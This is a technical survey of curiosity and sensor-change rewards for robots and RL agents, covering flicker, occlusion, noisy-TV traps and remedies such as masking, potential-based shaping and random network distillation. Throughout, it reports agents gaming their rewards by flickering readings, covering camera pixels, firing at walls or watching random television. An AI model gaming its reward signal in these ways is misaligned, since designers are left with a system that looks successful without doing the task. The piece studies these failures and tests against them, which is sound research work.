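$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 100$$

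$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50$$

$$1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \dots = \frac{1}{1+\gamma} \approx 0.5$$

If the reading instead rises to 1 and stays there, all three formulas give a reward of 1. The first formula therefore rewards flicker a hundred times as much as a lasting change, the second fifty times as much, and signed change half as much.

The same result holds for any sequence of readings. Collecting the terms that contain each reading gives

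$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (z_{t+1} - z_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t z_{t+1} \; - \; z_0$$

The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of all future readings minus the present one. An agent maximises it by getting the reading high and keeping it high. The set-point reward for the highest value encourages the same behaviour, and over an unlimited horizon the two rewards rank policies identically. Hertweck and colleagues found little difference between them in simulated lifting.

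Signed change closely resembles potential-based reward shaping, a standard way to add guidance to a task reward. The designer chooses a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and Wiewiora (2003) gives the added reward as

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If Φ is the reading, a rise from 0 to 1 gives a reward of 0.99. The fall that follows gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two cancel exactly. Signed change lacks the factor γ, so it gives 1 for the rise, and the agent has a net gain of 0.01 after the first cycle. The return of 0.5 is the sum of these small gains.

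| Reward | Reading alternates indefinitely | Reading changes once and stays |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 100 | 1 |
| Increases only | about 50 | 1 |
| Signed change | about 0.5 | 1 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0 |

The potential-based reward in the bottom row cancels exactly, so over an unlimited horizon it adds up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Adding it to a task reward therefore cannot change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lack this form. In a notorious case from that period, an agent meant to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop and collected its shaping reward repeatedly. As the only reward, though, a potential difference gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. Hertweck and colleagues train separate policies on sensor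 rewards alone, so they need a formula that still favours a lasting change.

### Why covering pixels still pays

Signed change penalises a reading that returns to its earlier value. If the agent's arm covers part of the view and stays there, the reading doesn't return, so the formula treats the covered view exactly like a moved block.

Suppose a strip of the basket in the block's colour fills columns 0 to 39, with the block at columns 44 to 51 as before. The mean over all 48 matching columns is about 24.2. If the arm pushes the block to the right edge, the block moves 12 columns but the mean rises by only 2, because the block supplies only 8 of the 48 columns. If the arm instead covers columns 0 to 19 of the strip and holds still, the mean rises by about 10.5, so covering the strip yields about five times as much reward as pushing the block. Without the strip, hiding the left half of the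 block would shift the mean by 2 columns, while a full push would shift it by 12.

The danger therefore grows with the share of matching pixels that the arm can hide but can't move. This fits the experiments, where matching background caused harm only when there was a lot of it. A designer can estimate the danger before training by holding an arm-sized shape in front of a still image and comparing the largest shift it produces with the largest shift from moving the object. Hertweck and colleagues note that one could filter out the background, but leave this to future work.

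### Holding the last reading

When no pixel matches the colour, the program has no mean to compute, so it keeps the last known value. If it returned 0 instead, the block would seem to jump to the left edge whenever it disappeared, and a policy trained to decrease the reading could earn almost the full range of the reading as reward by covering the block once.

The held value can become wrong while the block is hidden, which matters most with the set-point reward. If the arm pushes the block to the right and then covers it, the reading stays high until the block reappears, so the agent keeps receiving reward at every step even if the block slides back behind the gripper. The rule also does nothing about partial covering, since a single visible column is enough to produce a new reading.

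### Two cameras, and the results on the real arm

For lifting on the real arm, the rewards came from two cameras at right angles. The program calculated a signed-change reward for each image and added the two, so a policy got the maximum only by moving the mean in the intended direction in both images.

Adding the two cameras' rewards is a weaker safeguard against blocked views than requiring the cameras to agree. In the example with the strip, covering one camera's view earns 10.5/63, or 0.17, from that camera alone, while a real push visible in both earns 0.03 from each, so the sum still favours covering. Taking the smaller of the two rewards would reverse this, because covering one view would then earn nothing. However, this stricter rule would also give almost no reward for a push straight across one camera's view, because that push moves the block towards or away from the other camera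 and hardly changes its horizontal position in that camera's image. Lifting would keep its reward because it raises the block in both images. Neither rule deals with a gripper that closes around the block and hides it from both cameras.

Hertweck and colleagues gave the arm four image rewards plus two for switching the touch sensor on and off. The agent first pushed the block around, then learned to move it to the sides of the basket, and grasped it soon after the first touch rewards. It lifted the block reliably after about 9,000 episodes, or 6 days of training. In another run, they summed the rewards over many colour ranges and replaced the block several times with objects of other colours and shapes. Performance dropped after each replacement and then recovered.

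The other real-robot task was ball-in-a-cup, in which the arm swings up a ball on a 40-centimetre string and catches it in a cup fixed to its wrist. With the same four signed-change rewards and a reward of 1 for a catch, the agent learned this in about 4,000 episodes, or 3 days. To help prevent blocked views, the designers limited the joints so that the ball and cup were always visible to both cameras, and used a woven net for the cup so that the ball would be visible even inside it.

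These runs are good evidence that signed change can guide a real robot to a rare reward. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards resist exploitation, because no run on the real arm removed the second camera or the joint limits.

### Masking the robot's body out of the image

Colour masks require the designer to know the colour of the objects that matter. It may be easier to describe what doesn't matter, since a robot looks the same in every task. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023), in *ALAN*, built a robot that explores two toy kitchens by seeking visual change after a segmentation network has removed the robot from each image. They trained the network, m, on 200 images. A second pretrained network, Ψ, supplies visual features, and the change between two images depends on both pixels and features:

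$$c(o_i, o_j) = f\left( \lVert m(o_i) - m(o_j) \rVert, \; \lVert \Psi(m(o_i)) - \Psi(m(o_j)) \rVert \right)$$

The function f blurs the images to suppress shadows and reflections, applies a threshold, and outputs a black-and-white map of the pixels that changed. ALAN seeks large changes and changes it can't yet predict, which it recognises when several models trained on the same data make different predictions.

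Mendonca and colleagues compared each image with the first image of the attempt, because the change between consecutive frames was too small to detect reliably. This also discourages flicker, since a cabinet door that the robot leaves open counts as changed at every later step, while one that swings open and shut counts as changed at only about half of them.

The robot explored six objects, with roughly 100 to 150 attempts of 20 steps for each. Mendonca and colleagues then showed it pictures of goals and tested four of them, ten trials each:

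| Method | Open cabinet | Lift knife | Open fridge | Open top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA (seeks uncertainty over the whole image) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked change only | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| ALAN (masked change plus uncertainty about it) | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

LEXA, the earlier method, spent much of its exploration improving its model of the arm, which took up a large part of the image. This supports the case for masking, but the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because LEXA also has a different objective and the experiments didn't include ALAN without the mask.

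Simply painting the robot's pixels black would leave a loophole. If the gripper moves in front of a block, the block's pixels turn from coloured to black, and the program still counts a change. A safer calculation uses only the pixels that the robot covers in neither image. With M = 1 where the robot appears and 0 elsewhere,

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_x (1 - M_0(x))(1 - M_t(x)) \, |o_t(x) - o_0(x)|}{\sum_x (1 - M_0(x))(1 - M_t(x))}$$

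Under this formula, a gripper that waves in front of a still scene gets no reward if the mask is accurate and the light is steady. If it pushes a block, it gets the reward once the arm has moved out of the way. But the mask covers only the robot, so the agent can still get reward by holding a cloth in front of the lens or swinging a cupboard door across the view, since both change many unmasked pixels.

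Masks are also imperfect. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) measures them by intersection over union, the number of pixels inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the number inside either one. It reports scores of about 0.67 to 0.71 against cluttered backgrounds, while the method it compares with scored 0.15 against one of these backgrounds and 0.25 against another. But even at 0.7, nearly a third of the pixels in the combined outline are wrong, and this error will move with the arm. A designer could widen the mask to be safe, but that would hide more of whatever the gripper touches.

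A robot can find its own outline by looking for what moves when it moves, but *DIJE* (2025) shows that the label "robot" can spread from the arm to a person moving in the background. The remedy was to update the label using the image motion that the robot's own movement should produce, rather than the observed motion. For a reward, a label that spreads too far has the opposite effect to a mask that is too small, hiding changes that should count. A block in the gripper moves with the hand, so a label based on motion could well spread to the block just as the grasp succeeds.

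### Panoramic views for a robot that turns

A robot with a camera on its body can change every pixel by turning on the spot. Masking its body doesn't help, because the camera's movement causes the change.

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, removed this change by measuring it on a panorama. They took four views, facing north, east, south and west, and joined them in that order regardless of which way the agent faced. A turn on the spot then leaves the panorama exactly as it was, while an opened door or a missing key alters it. The policy still received only the ordinary forward view. The reward combined the number of times the agent had met the new view, N(s′), with the number of times it had met this particular change, N(c):

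$$r_t = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}, \qquad c = \text{pano}(s') - \text{pano}(s)$$

The method counts "no change" as a type of change. This count grows quickly, so the reward for turning soon shrinks. The reward also shrinks for any other change that the agent repeats many times, such as picking up and dropping one key in the same place. The method resets the counts at random, on average once every 1,000 steps, to keep the reward from disappearing.

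Parisi and colleagues tested the idea in MiniGrid, a set of small simulated worlds with keys, doors and boxes. When they rewarded rare changes in the forward view alone, turning left or right made up about 70% of the agent's actions. With panoramic views, that share fell to about 21%, while picking up, dropping and opening things rose from 5% to 20%.

Even so, the panorama alone did not produce good exploration. An agent rewarded only for rare panoramic changes spent 58% of its actions moving forward, since this also changes the panorama. It reached the goal in about 18% of test episodes before any training on the task. An agent given the full reward, which also uses counts of forward views, reached it in about 34%, and one rewarded only for counts of forward views reached it in 28%. These results come from simulation, where a program can easily render four views. A real robot would need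 cameras facing in all directions, and it could still change the panorama by waving its arm in front of one of them.

### Predicting the robot's own contribution

Where a mask or panorama is impractical, a model can estimate how much of the change the robot's movement should cause. Similarly, the nervous system uses a copy of its motor command, which physiologists call an "efference copy", to discount the sensations that the body's own movement will produce.

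*DINO-Explorer* (Jin, Lessa and colleagues, 2026) applied this to an underwater robot that must pick out interesting events in its video. A fixed vision network summarises each frame, a second network predicts the next summary from the previous 50, and the prediction error is the surprise signal. To discount the robot's manoeuvres, the predictor also receives the average horizontal and vertical image motion, in place of motor data, which are often unreliable under water. On 178 minutes of footage from the North Sea, this correction removed 45.5% of the false alarms. The F1 score, which balances missed events against false alarms, rose from 46.4% to 62.2%. A much simpler signal, the change in the summary from one frame to the next, scored 59.5%, so much of the gain only made up for a weakness of the uncorrected predictor.

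Jin and colleagues used the signal to select recorded footage, not to train a robot, so no agent had the chance to search for movements that the correction misses. Waving an arm close to the lens would be an obvious candidate, because it could change the image a lot without producing the even motion that a turning vehicle causes.

*Learning to See through Action* does train simulated arms on a corrected signal. To stop large movements from paying more, the system, called DySCOVER, learns a reference level b, the error it should expect for the current view, action and history. The reward depends on how far the actual error e exceeds it:

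$$r_t = \max\left(0, \; \log(e_t + \epsilon) - \log(b_t + \epsilon)\right)$$

The small constant ε keeps the logarithms finite. Training begins in a scene without objects, so that the model learns what the arm's own movements look like before there is anything to touch. The test measured how accurately the vision model reconstructed 3,000 separate images. The baseline was an arm rewarded only for views that were hard to reconstruct. Adding the raw prediction error to this reward lowered the reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the corrected one lowered it by 14.5%. However, the formula rewards errors above the reference without penalizing errors below it, which is the same asymmetry that let the arm gain reward by waving. If an action makes the error fluctuate at random, the upward swings can keep earning reward unless the reference is high enough that they don't exceed it.

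### Following the object instead of the image

Some recent robot rewards track points on the object instead of measuring change across the whole image. *GenFlowRL* (2025) combines the task reward with a reward for matching the object's observed motion to motion produced by a generative model, so moving the gripper alone earns no reward.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines tracked points with potential-based shaping. Its system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions. A language model uses five demonstrations to write a short program that converts the positions into a progress score. The arm receives the potential difference of that score on top of the task reward. After 20 minutes of training with FLORA, a real arm succeeded in all 20 trials of opening a box and all 20 of inserting a peg. With the best competing learned reward,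 it succeeded in 8 and 5 trials respectively, but caught up within 40 minutes. On unscrewing a light bulb, the arm succeeded in 9 of 20 trials after an hour with FLORA and in none with the competing reward.

Because gains and losses in reward cancel exactly, an arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends with almost the same total reward as one that never grasped it, which makes learning unstable. Xu and colleagues therefore added a record of the highest milestone reached, which a later failure does not erase, and also put this record in potential form.

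They describe the result as "eliminating reward hacking by construction", which is too strong. The proof covers the added reward and assumes that the task reward is sound. It also applies to an unlimited horizon. If training treats an attempt of N steps as complete, the sum leaves a remainder of

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, this includes about 13% of the final potential, so an arm could gain by finishing in a position that the tracker wrongly registers as progress. The milestones might make this easier, because one false reading during the attempt can permanently set a milestone. Xu and colleagues tested the score under new camera angles, positions and objects, but in the simulated tests they kept the gripper and objects visible throughout. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) addresses blocked views by inserting hands, boards and cloth into a learned scorer's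 training images while leaving the correct progress value unchanged.

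## Testing whether unpredictable images trap the agent

Masks, panoramas and motion models discount change that follows predictably from the robot's own movement. They don't help with a television showing static, because no model can predict the next frame. An agent rewarded for prediction error may therefore stay in front of the screen. This problem is easy to derive algebraically, but its severity in experiments has ranged from slow learning to a near-total collapse of exploration, so a designer has to test for it.

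### Why the error stops falling

Suppose that the next observation is a random number y with mean μ and variance σ², and that the forward model predicts c. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-c)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

Training can reduce the second term, the reducible error, to zero by moving the prediction to the mean. It can't change the first term, the irreducible noise, which depends only on the world. The agent's reward is the sum of both terms.

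Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the reducible part again. If someone trained many copies of the model on different samples of experience, the average prediction might miss μ, and the individual predictions ŷ would scatter around that average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat{y})^2\right] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-\mu\right)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}_{\text{scatter}}$$

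They argue that a curious agent should go where the scatter is large, since more experience will reduce it. But the agent observes only the total, which can be large even when the scatter is small.

A simple example shows when an unpredictable image traps an agent. At each step, the agent can look at either a screen or a corridor, and its reward is its squared prediction error. The screen's brightness is 0 or 20 with equal chance. The best prediction is 10, which is always wrong by 10, so the screen gives a reward of 100 per step. The corridor is new to the agent but entirely predictable. Its squared error starts at 900 and falls by a tenth with each visit, so after n visits the next reward is 900 × 0.9ⁿ.

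| Visits to the corridor so far | Reward for another visit | Reward for watching the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 10 | 314 | 100 |
| 20 | 109 | 100 |
| 21 | 98 | 100 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 100 |

From step 22 onwards, the screen gives more reward than the corridor. A second, identical corridor could draw the agent away again, but only if it were nearby. Its first 21 visits would give about 5,900 more reward than 21 steps at the screen, and each step spent walking gives up the 100 available there. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worthwhile only if walking there and back takes fewer than 60 steps, assuming the agent already knows what the corridor holds.

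### Traps without randomness

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why prediction error can be high:

- Scarce data: the model has seen few similar examples.
- Randomness: the thing to be predicted is itself random.
- An inadequate model: the model lacks necessary information, or is too simple for the pattern.
- Imperfect training: the network could represent a good answer, but training fails to find it.

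Prediction error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from scarce data. Error from randomness causes the noisy TV problem, in which unpredictable images can trap the agent. Error from an inadequate model or imperfect training can trap the agent even in a completely deterministic world.

Suppose a lamp repeats a fixed cycle of dark, dark, bright, with brightness 0 and 20 as before. A model that receives only the current image can't distinguish the first dark step from the second, so after a dark image it predicts 10 and is wrong by 10 every time. The agent therefore receives a reward of 100 on two steps out of three, indefinitely, although nothing about the lamp is random. A model that received the last two images would predict the lamp perfectly, and the reward would fall to zero.

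Randomness can also trap an agent when there is no screen in the environment. Burda and colleagues found this in *Montezuma's Revenge* when they compared two bonuses that differed only in what a network had to predict. One agent's network predicted features of the next image from the current image and the action. The other agent used random network distillation, in which the network receives the image that determines the answer, so chance plays no part. The games used "sticky actions", meaning the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The first agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, sticky actions make it impossible to know whether the next step will carry the character across, so the prediction error there never disappears.

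This agent scored 400, compared with 2,497 for a learner with no bonus and 8,152 for random network distillation. Similar behaviour appeared in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*, but in *Venture* the same bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, even though the actions were just as sticky. Randomness traps an agent only if the agent can easily return to it and the alternatives give less reward.

### The television in the maze

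*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* is the usual source for the claim that televisions trap curious agents, though most of the study is about where such agents succeed. It covers 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents with curiosity as their only reward outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when they predicted inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they predicted the features of a fixed random network. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. The paper suggests that game designers arrange their games so that seeking novelty leads the player onwards.

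The noise trap didn't appear in these games, so the researchers built a simulated maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus its curiosity reward. It never found the goal without the curiosity reward, but with it, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. Then the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

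The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of feature, but when the runs continued for long enough, the agents sometimes came to collect the goal reward consistently. People usually describe a stronger effect when they retell this result. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent as learning to "switch channels forever", and *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, a Google blog post by Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), describes it as staying in front of the television forever.

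The task reward probably explains the recoveries. Once the agent has reached the goal by chance a few times, it can learn to expect more reward from the goal than from the television. The study doesn't report how often agents recovered, and its curves normally average only three runs.

The experiment also fills a gap in the earlier evidence for inverse-dynamics features, which had worked well with white noise that the agent couldn't influence. When the agent controls the television, a new picture is strong evidence that it has just changed the channel. A network that learns to guess the action is therefore likely to keep the picture in its features, and the unpredictable picture then adds to the reward.

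### An agent that fired at walls

Savinov and colleagues found a similar trap without adding anything to the environment. They used DMLab, a simulator of first-person 3D mazes whose nine standard actions include firing a gadget. Each two-minute episode has a new layout and new wall textures. The agent earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal, then restarts at a random place. The curious agent combined PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with the intrinsic curiosity module. In the harder mazes, it learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition.

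According to Savinov and Lillicrap, the result of firing at a wall should be predictable in theory, but predicting it apparently requires a deeper knowledge of physics than the agent has. By Burda and colleagues' list, the error comes from the model or its training rather than from randomness.

To measure the damage, Savinov and colleagues removed the goal reward, divided the maze floor into cells, and counted how many cells each agent visited in an episode, averaging over 30 training runs. PPO without curiosity averaged 191 cells. It had no reward to learn from, so this is roughly what aimless movement achieves. The curious agent averaged 72.

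Removing the firing action hardly helped. The curious agent's score rose to 87, while plain PPO scored 217. In videos, the curious agent now lingered near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect that its view changes most between steps when it is near a wall, which increases the prediction error, but they didn't test this.

The curious agent's coverage also rose at first and then fell, so curiosity would have looked much more successful if training had stopped at the peak. Curiosity did far less harm when the goal reward was switched on. In the standard maze, the curious agent scored 23.8 points and plain PPO scored 27.0. In a harder version, where the agent never starts in the same room as the goal, curiosity raised the score from 8.6 to 11.2, but the results varied too much between runs for this increase to mean much.

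### Rewarding views that take many steps to reach

Changing the channel takes a single step, however surprising the new picture is. Savinov and colleagues therefore proposed episodic curiosity, which gives a bonus only for views that take many steps to reach from those the agent remembers.

The method needs an estimate of how many steps separate two views. A network learns this from pairs of images in the agent's own experience. It should output a number near 1 if the two images are at most k actions apart, and near 0 if they are much further apart. The main results use k = 5. The program also keeps a memory of up to 200 views from the current episode, stored as lists of numbers. It compares each new view with every stored one and takes the 90th percentile of the outputs as the similarity C. The maximum would be the natural choice, but a single bad estimate could spoil it. The bonus is then

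$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

In DMLab, α is 0.03 and β is 0.5. A view close to those in memory, with C = 0.9, gives the agent a bonus of −0.012, and a distant view, with C = 0.1, gives it 0.012. The program stores a view only if its bonus is positive. If it stored every view, the agent would always be one step away from something in memory and nothing would count as new. The program empties the memory at the start of each episode.

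The bonus makes firing unattractive, because the view after a shot is one step from the view before it. Savinov and Lillicrap say that a television with a limited number of channels also loses its appeal because, after enough switching, the agent has every show in memory, even though the order remains unpredictable.

Episodic curiosity covered far more of the maze than plain PPO or the curiosity module. Its area score was 475 when the comparison network trained beforehand on random movement, and 472 when it trained alongside the policy. Without the firing action, the scores were 492 and 457. An agent rewarded directly for entering new cells scored 796, but unlike the others, it needs access to its position on the map.

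The method depends on a good comparison network. When Savinov and colleagues used one trained in a single room with unchanging walls, the area score fell to 43, lower than the curiosity module's. Comparison networks trained in more similar levels still gave scores of 320 and 376. The method also makes training 1.84 times slower than plain PPO, compared with 1.09 times for the curiosity module.

### What different televisions cost

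Savinov and colleagues then filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. In three variants, the agent could use an extra action to switch the television to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs. The fourth variant showed new static at every step, and the fifth changed the static only when the agent used the extra action. Each table cell gives the points scored in the standard maze, then in the harder one.

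| Television | PPO alone | With curiosity module | Episodic, network trained beforehand | Episodic, network trained alongside | Reward for new cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 / 8.6 | 23.8 / 11.2 | 26.2 / 24.7 | 41.6 / 40.5 | 56.7 / 54.3 |
| 3 photographs, on action | 11.5 / 6.5 | 10.0 / 3.8 | 19.8 / 13.8 | 24.3 / 20.5 | 37.7 / 35.4 |
| 10 photographs, on action | 10.9 / 8.3 | 10.5 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 10.2 | 26.6 / 17.8 | 37.1 / 35.9 |
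| 30 photographs, on action | 8.5 / 6.3 | 6.9 / 4.9 | 13.1 / 7.4 | 18.5 / 16.8 | 37.4 / 36.3 |
| Static at every step | 11.6 / 8.7 | 7.7 / 6.0 | 18.7 / 13.4 | 28.2 / 26.0 | 38.8 / 35.5 |
| Static, on action | 9.8 / 6.1 | 7.6 / 5.7 | 14.8 / 11.3 | 18.9 / 12.5 | 39.3 / 35.4 |

Episodic curiosity scored higher than PPO and the curiosity module in every variant, but it still lost a lot of points. The agent in the last column also lost about a third of its points, even though the television can't inflate its reward for new cells, which ignores the image. Part of the loss must therefore have another cause, most likely that the television hides a quarter of the view from the policy.

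Constant static hurt the episodic agent whose network trained alongside the policy about as much as it hurt the reference agent. The episodic agent lost 32% in the standard maze and 36% in the harder one, while the reference agent lost 32% and 35%. When the agent could trigger the static, the episodic agent's loss roughly doubled, to 55% and 69%, while the reference agent lost only 31% and 35%.

A small set of photographs is enough to keep a prediction-error reward going. If a television picks at random among k unrelated pictures, the irreducible squared error is on average (k−1)/k of what an endless supply of such pictures would give, which is two thirds for 3 pictures and 97% for 30. A memory can exhaust a small set, but a larger one takes longer. With the network trained beforehand, the episodic agent's score fell from 19.8 to 13.1 in the standard maze as the set grew from 3 to 30, and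 from 13.8 to 7.4 in the harder maze, only slightly above the 6.3 of plain PPO.

These scores count less against the curiosity module than the area scores do, because plain PPO's score fell almost as much as the module's in the standard maze. In the harder maze, though, the module scored slightly higher than PPO without a television and lower than PPO with every television.

A second group, Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), repeated the test with constant static in *Prioritized Generative Replay*. They trained each agent ten times for 10 million steps, half as many steps as in the original. In the standard and harder mazes, PPO scored 7.3 and 4.1, the curiosity module 5.6 and 2.8, and episodic curiosity 16.3 and 12.9, the same order as in the original. They also tried random network distillation, which scored 8.2 and 4.0, about the same as PPO alone. Its prediction problem contains no randomness,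 but it rewards new images, and static makes every image new.

### A test procedure

A designer can check whether a reward resists noise before training any agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave a forward model pairs of handwritten digits. After a 0, the second image was always an exact copy of the first. After a 1, it was a random digit from 2 to 9. A reward that resists noise should eventually be equal for both kinds of pair, but ordinary squared error stayed much higher for the random ones. A reward that fails this check is probably not worth testing on a robot.

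The next step is to train the agent under several conditions and compare them on a held-out measure, an outcome measurement that the reward doesn't use. For the arm and basket, this could be how far the block travels, recorded by a motion-capture system the agent can't access. A tablet next to the basket can serve as the television.

| Condition | Set-up for the arm | What poor results would suggest |
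|---|---|---|
| No noise | The tablet is off | The model is inadequate or its training imperfect |
| Passive noise | The tablet shows new static at every step | Noise attracts the agent even when it can't control it |
| Action-triggered noise | The static changes only when the gripper opens | The agent produces noise for the reward |
| Finite set of images | Opening the gripper brings up one of 30 photographs at random | The reward keeps paying for pictures the agent already knows |

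Each condition also needs a run of the same learner without the sensory reward. Ideally, a third agent would be rewarded directly on the held-out measure, like the DMLab agent that earned reward for new cells. Without these comparisons, a designer can't separate the effect of the trap from that of a partly hidden view or a useless extra action.

Passing a test with passive noise, which the agent does not control, is weak evidence that a method will pass the harder test, in which the agent can trigger the noise. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) builds on the idea of counting steps between views. Its experiments added random values to every observation in MiniGrid, so that no two were identical. A count-based method failed completely, two methods that measure similarity still worked reasonably well, and the paper's own method did best. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du,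 2025) later tested that best-performing method with noise that the agent could trigger, and the method's coverage fell from 82% to 54%.

The test used *MountainCar*, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. An extra control froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The noise didn't affect an agent that left this control alone. Curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features covered 91% of the bins without the noise, almost level with the best of the seven methods. With the noise it covered 13%, the lowest of all. A designer who tested only without the noise could easily have chosen this method. The comparison had no agent without curiosity, so some of each drop may come from time lost to using the extra control at random.

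The same paper includes a 3D maze. One version has a wall of flickering pixels, and another replaces the whole view with a random photograph whenever the agent chooses to stand still. Here too, the existing methods' performance dropped most when an action triggered the noise.

The held-out measure should count places visited or objects moved, because a television can supply any number of new images to an agent that stays still. A small artificial world lets researchers separate movement from new images exactly. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a 30 by 30 grid in which movement is fully predictable, but the cells in one half show random pictures. The agent starts on the boundary between the halves. The experiments include two versions of random network distillation, one that receives the agent's coordinates and one that receives the pictures, to distinguish novelty of place from novelty of image.

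The end-of-episode signal and the length of training can also make a test for traps misleading. An agent that learns when an episode has ended may do well without curiosity. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that in the game *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score, and removes the end-of-episode signal for this reason. The DMLab agent looked best early in training and then got worse, while some of the agents with a television in their maze looked stuck and later recovered. A designer should therefore continue every run well past the first peak and plot the held-out measure throughout training.

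## Taking unpredictable noise out of the reward

If an agent fails these tests, its designer needs a reward that keeps the reducible part of the prediction error and drops the irreducible noise. The agent observes only the sum of the two, so every remedy has to separate them indirectly. Most remedies work against only some kinds of noise, and noise that the agent triggers is usually the hardest to remove.

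### Predicting the output of a random network

Burda and colleagues take chance out of the prediction problem itself. Their method, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second, $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce those numbers from the same observation, and its error is the reward:

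$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the agent tosses a coin. A forward model must guess how the coin will land and will be wrong half the time. The network $\hat{f}$ instead receives a picture of the coin after it has landed, and the correct output for that picture is always the same. Burda and colleagues therefore claim that the method "obviates" randomness and an inadequate model, two of the four sources of prediction error. The claim about an inadequate model holds because both networks can have the same design, so $\hat{f}$ could in principle match f exactly.

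This raises the objection that a perfect training method might find f itself, making the error zero even on images the agent had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training $\hat{f}$ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new ones, so ordinary training doesn't generalise far enough to spoil the signal. The fixed network can't adapt to the scale of its input, so the program must rescale every observation first. Otherwise the outputs may hardly differ from one image to the next.

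The method explores well when the images repeat. With no game reward, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and found 21 in one run.

The claim does not hold for television static, because every frame is a new image and the error therefore comes from scarce data, the only source of error the method is meant to reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a grid of rooms, one of which contained noise that the agent could not influence. An agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained to reach a goal. It also visited 91% of all states, compared with 36% for the other agent. The higher figure is a bad sign here, because the noise multiplied the number of states. A designer who measures exploration by counting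 states has to exclude the noisy part of the observation.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate problem, that the reward shrinks at different speeds for different images. In this later variant, the target for an image is a fresh random sample at each visit, drawn from a distribution with a fixed mean and variance σ². After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n samples, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/n. The reward is this squared distance, so it approximates a visit count, much like the coin-flipping method. The variant scored 8,239 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 5,494 for the original. But a more accurate count doesn't help with static, because the true count of every new frame is zero.

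### Rewarding disagreement between models

Another approach keeps the forward model but trains several copies of it. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions. With K models and an average prediction $\bar{f}$, it is, up to a constant factor,

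$$r_t = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(o_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(o_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

In an unfamiliar situation, the models have little data and their predictions differ. As data accumulate, their predictions converge. For a random event, each model learns to predict the average outcome, so the predictions converge even though they all remain wrong. Pathak and colleagues also have in mind events that are merely too hard to predict, such as how each key will fall when a robot arm moves a bunch of keys.

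The reward has to be computed from the models' predictions, not their errors. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 0 and 20, their errors are equally large but their predictions are far apart. In the Atari experiments, a version that rewarded variance in the errors did significantly worse.

The formula does not contain the next observation, so an agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this property in an agent called Plan2Explore. The agent learns a world model, which compresses camera images into a short internal state and predicts how that state will change. Five small networks predict the features of the next image from this state and an action. The exploration policy trains only on sequences that the world model generates, and it learns to seek situations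 where the five networks are likely to disagree. An agent that receives its reward only after acting tends to return to places that were new on its last visit.

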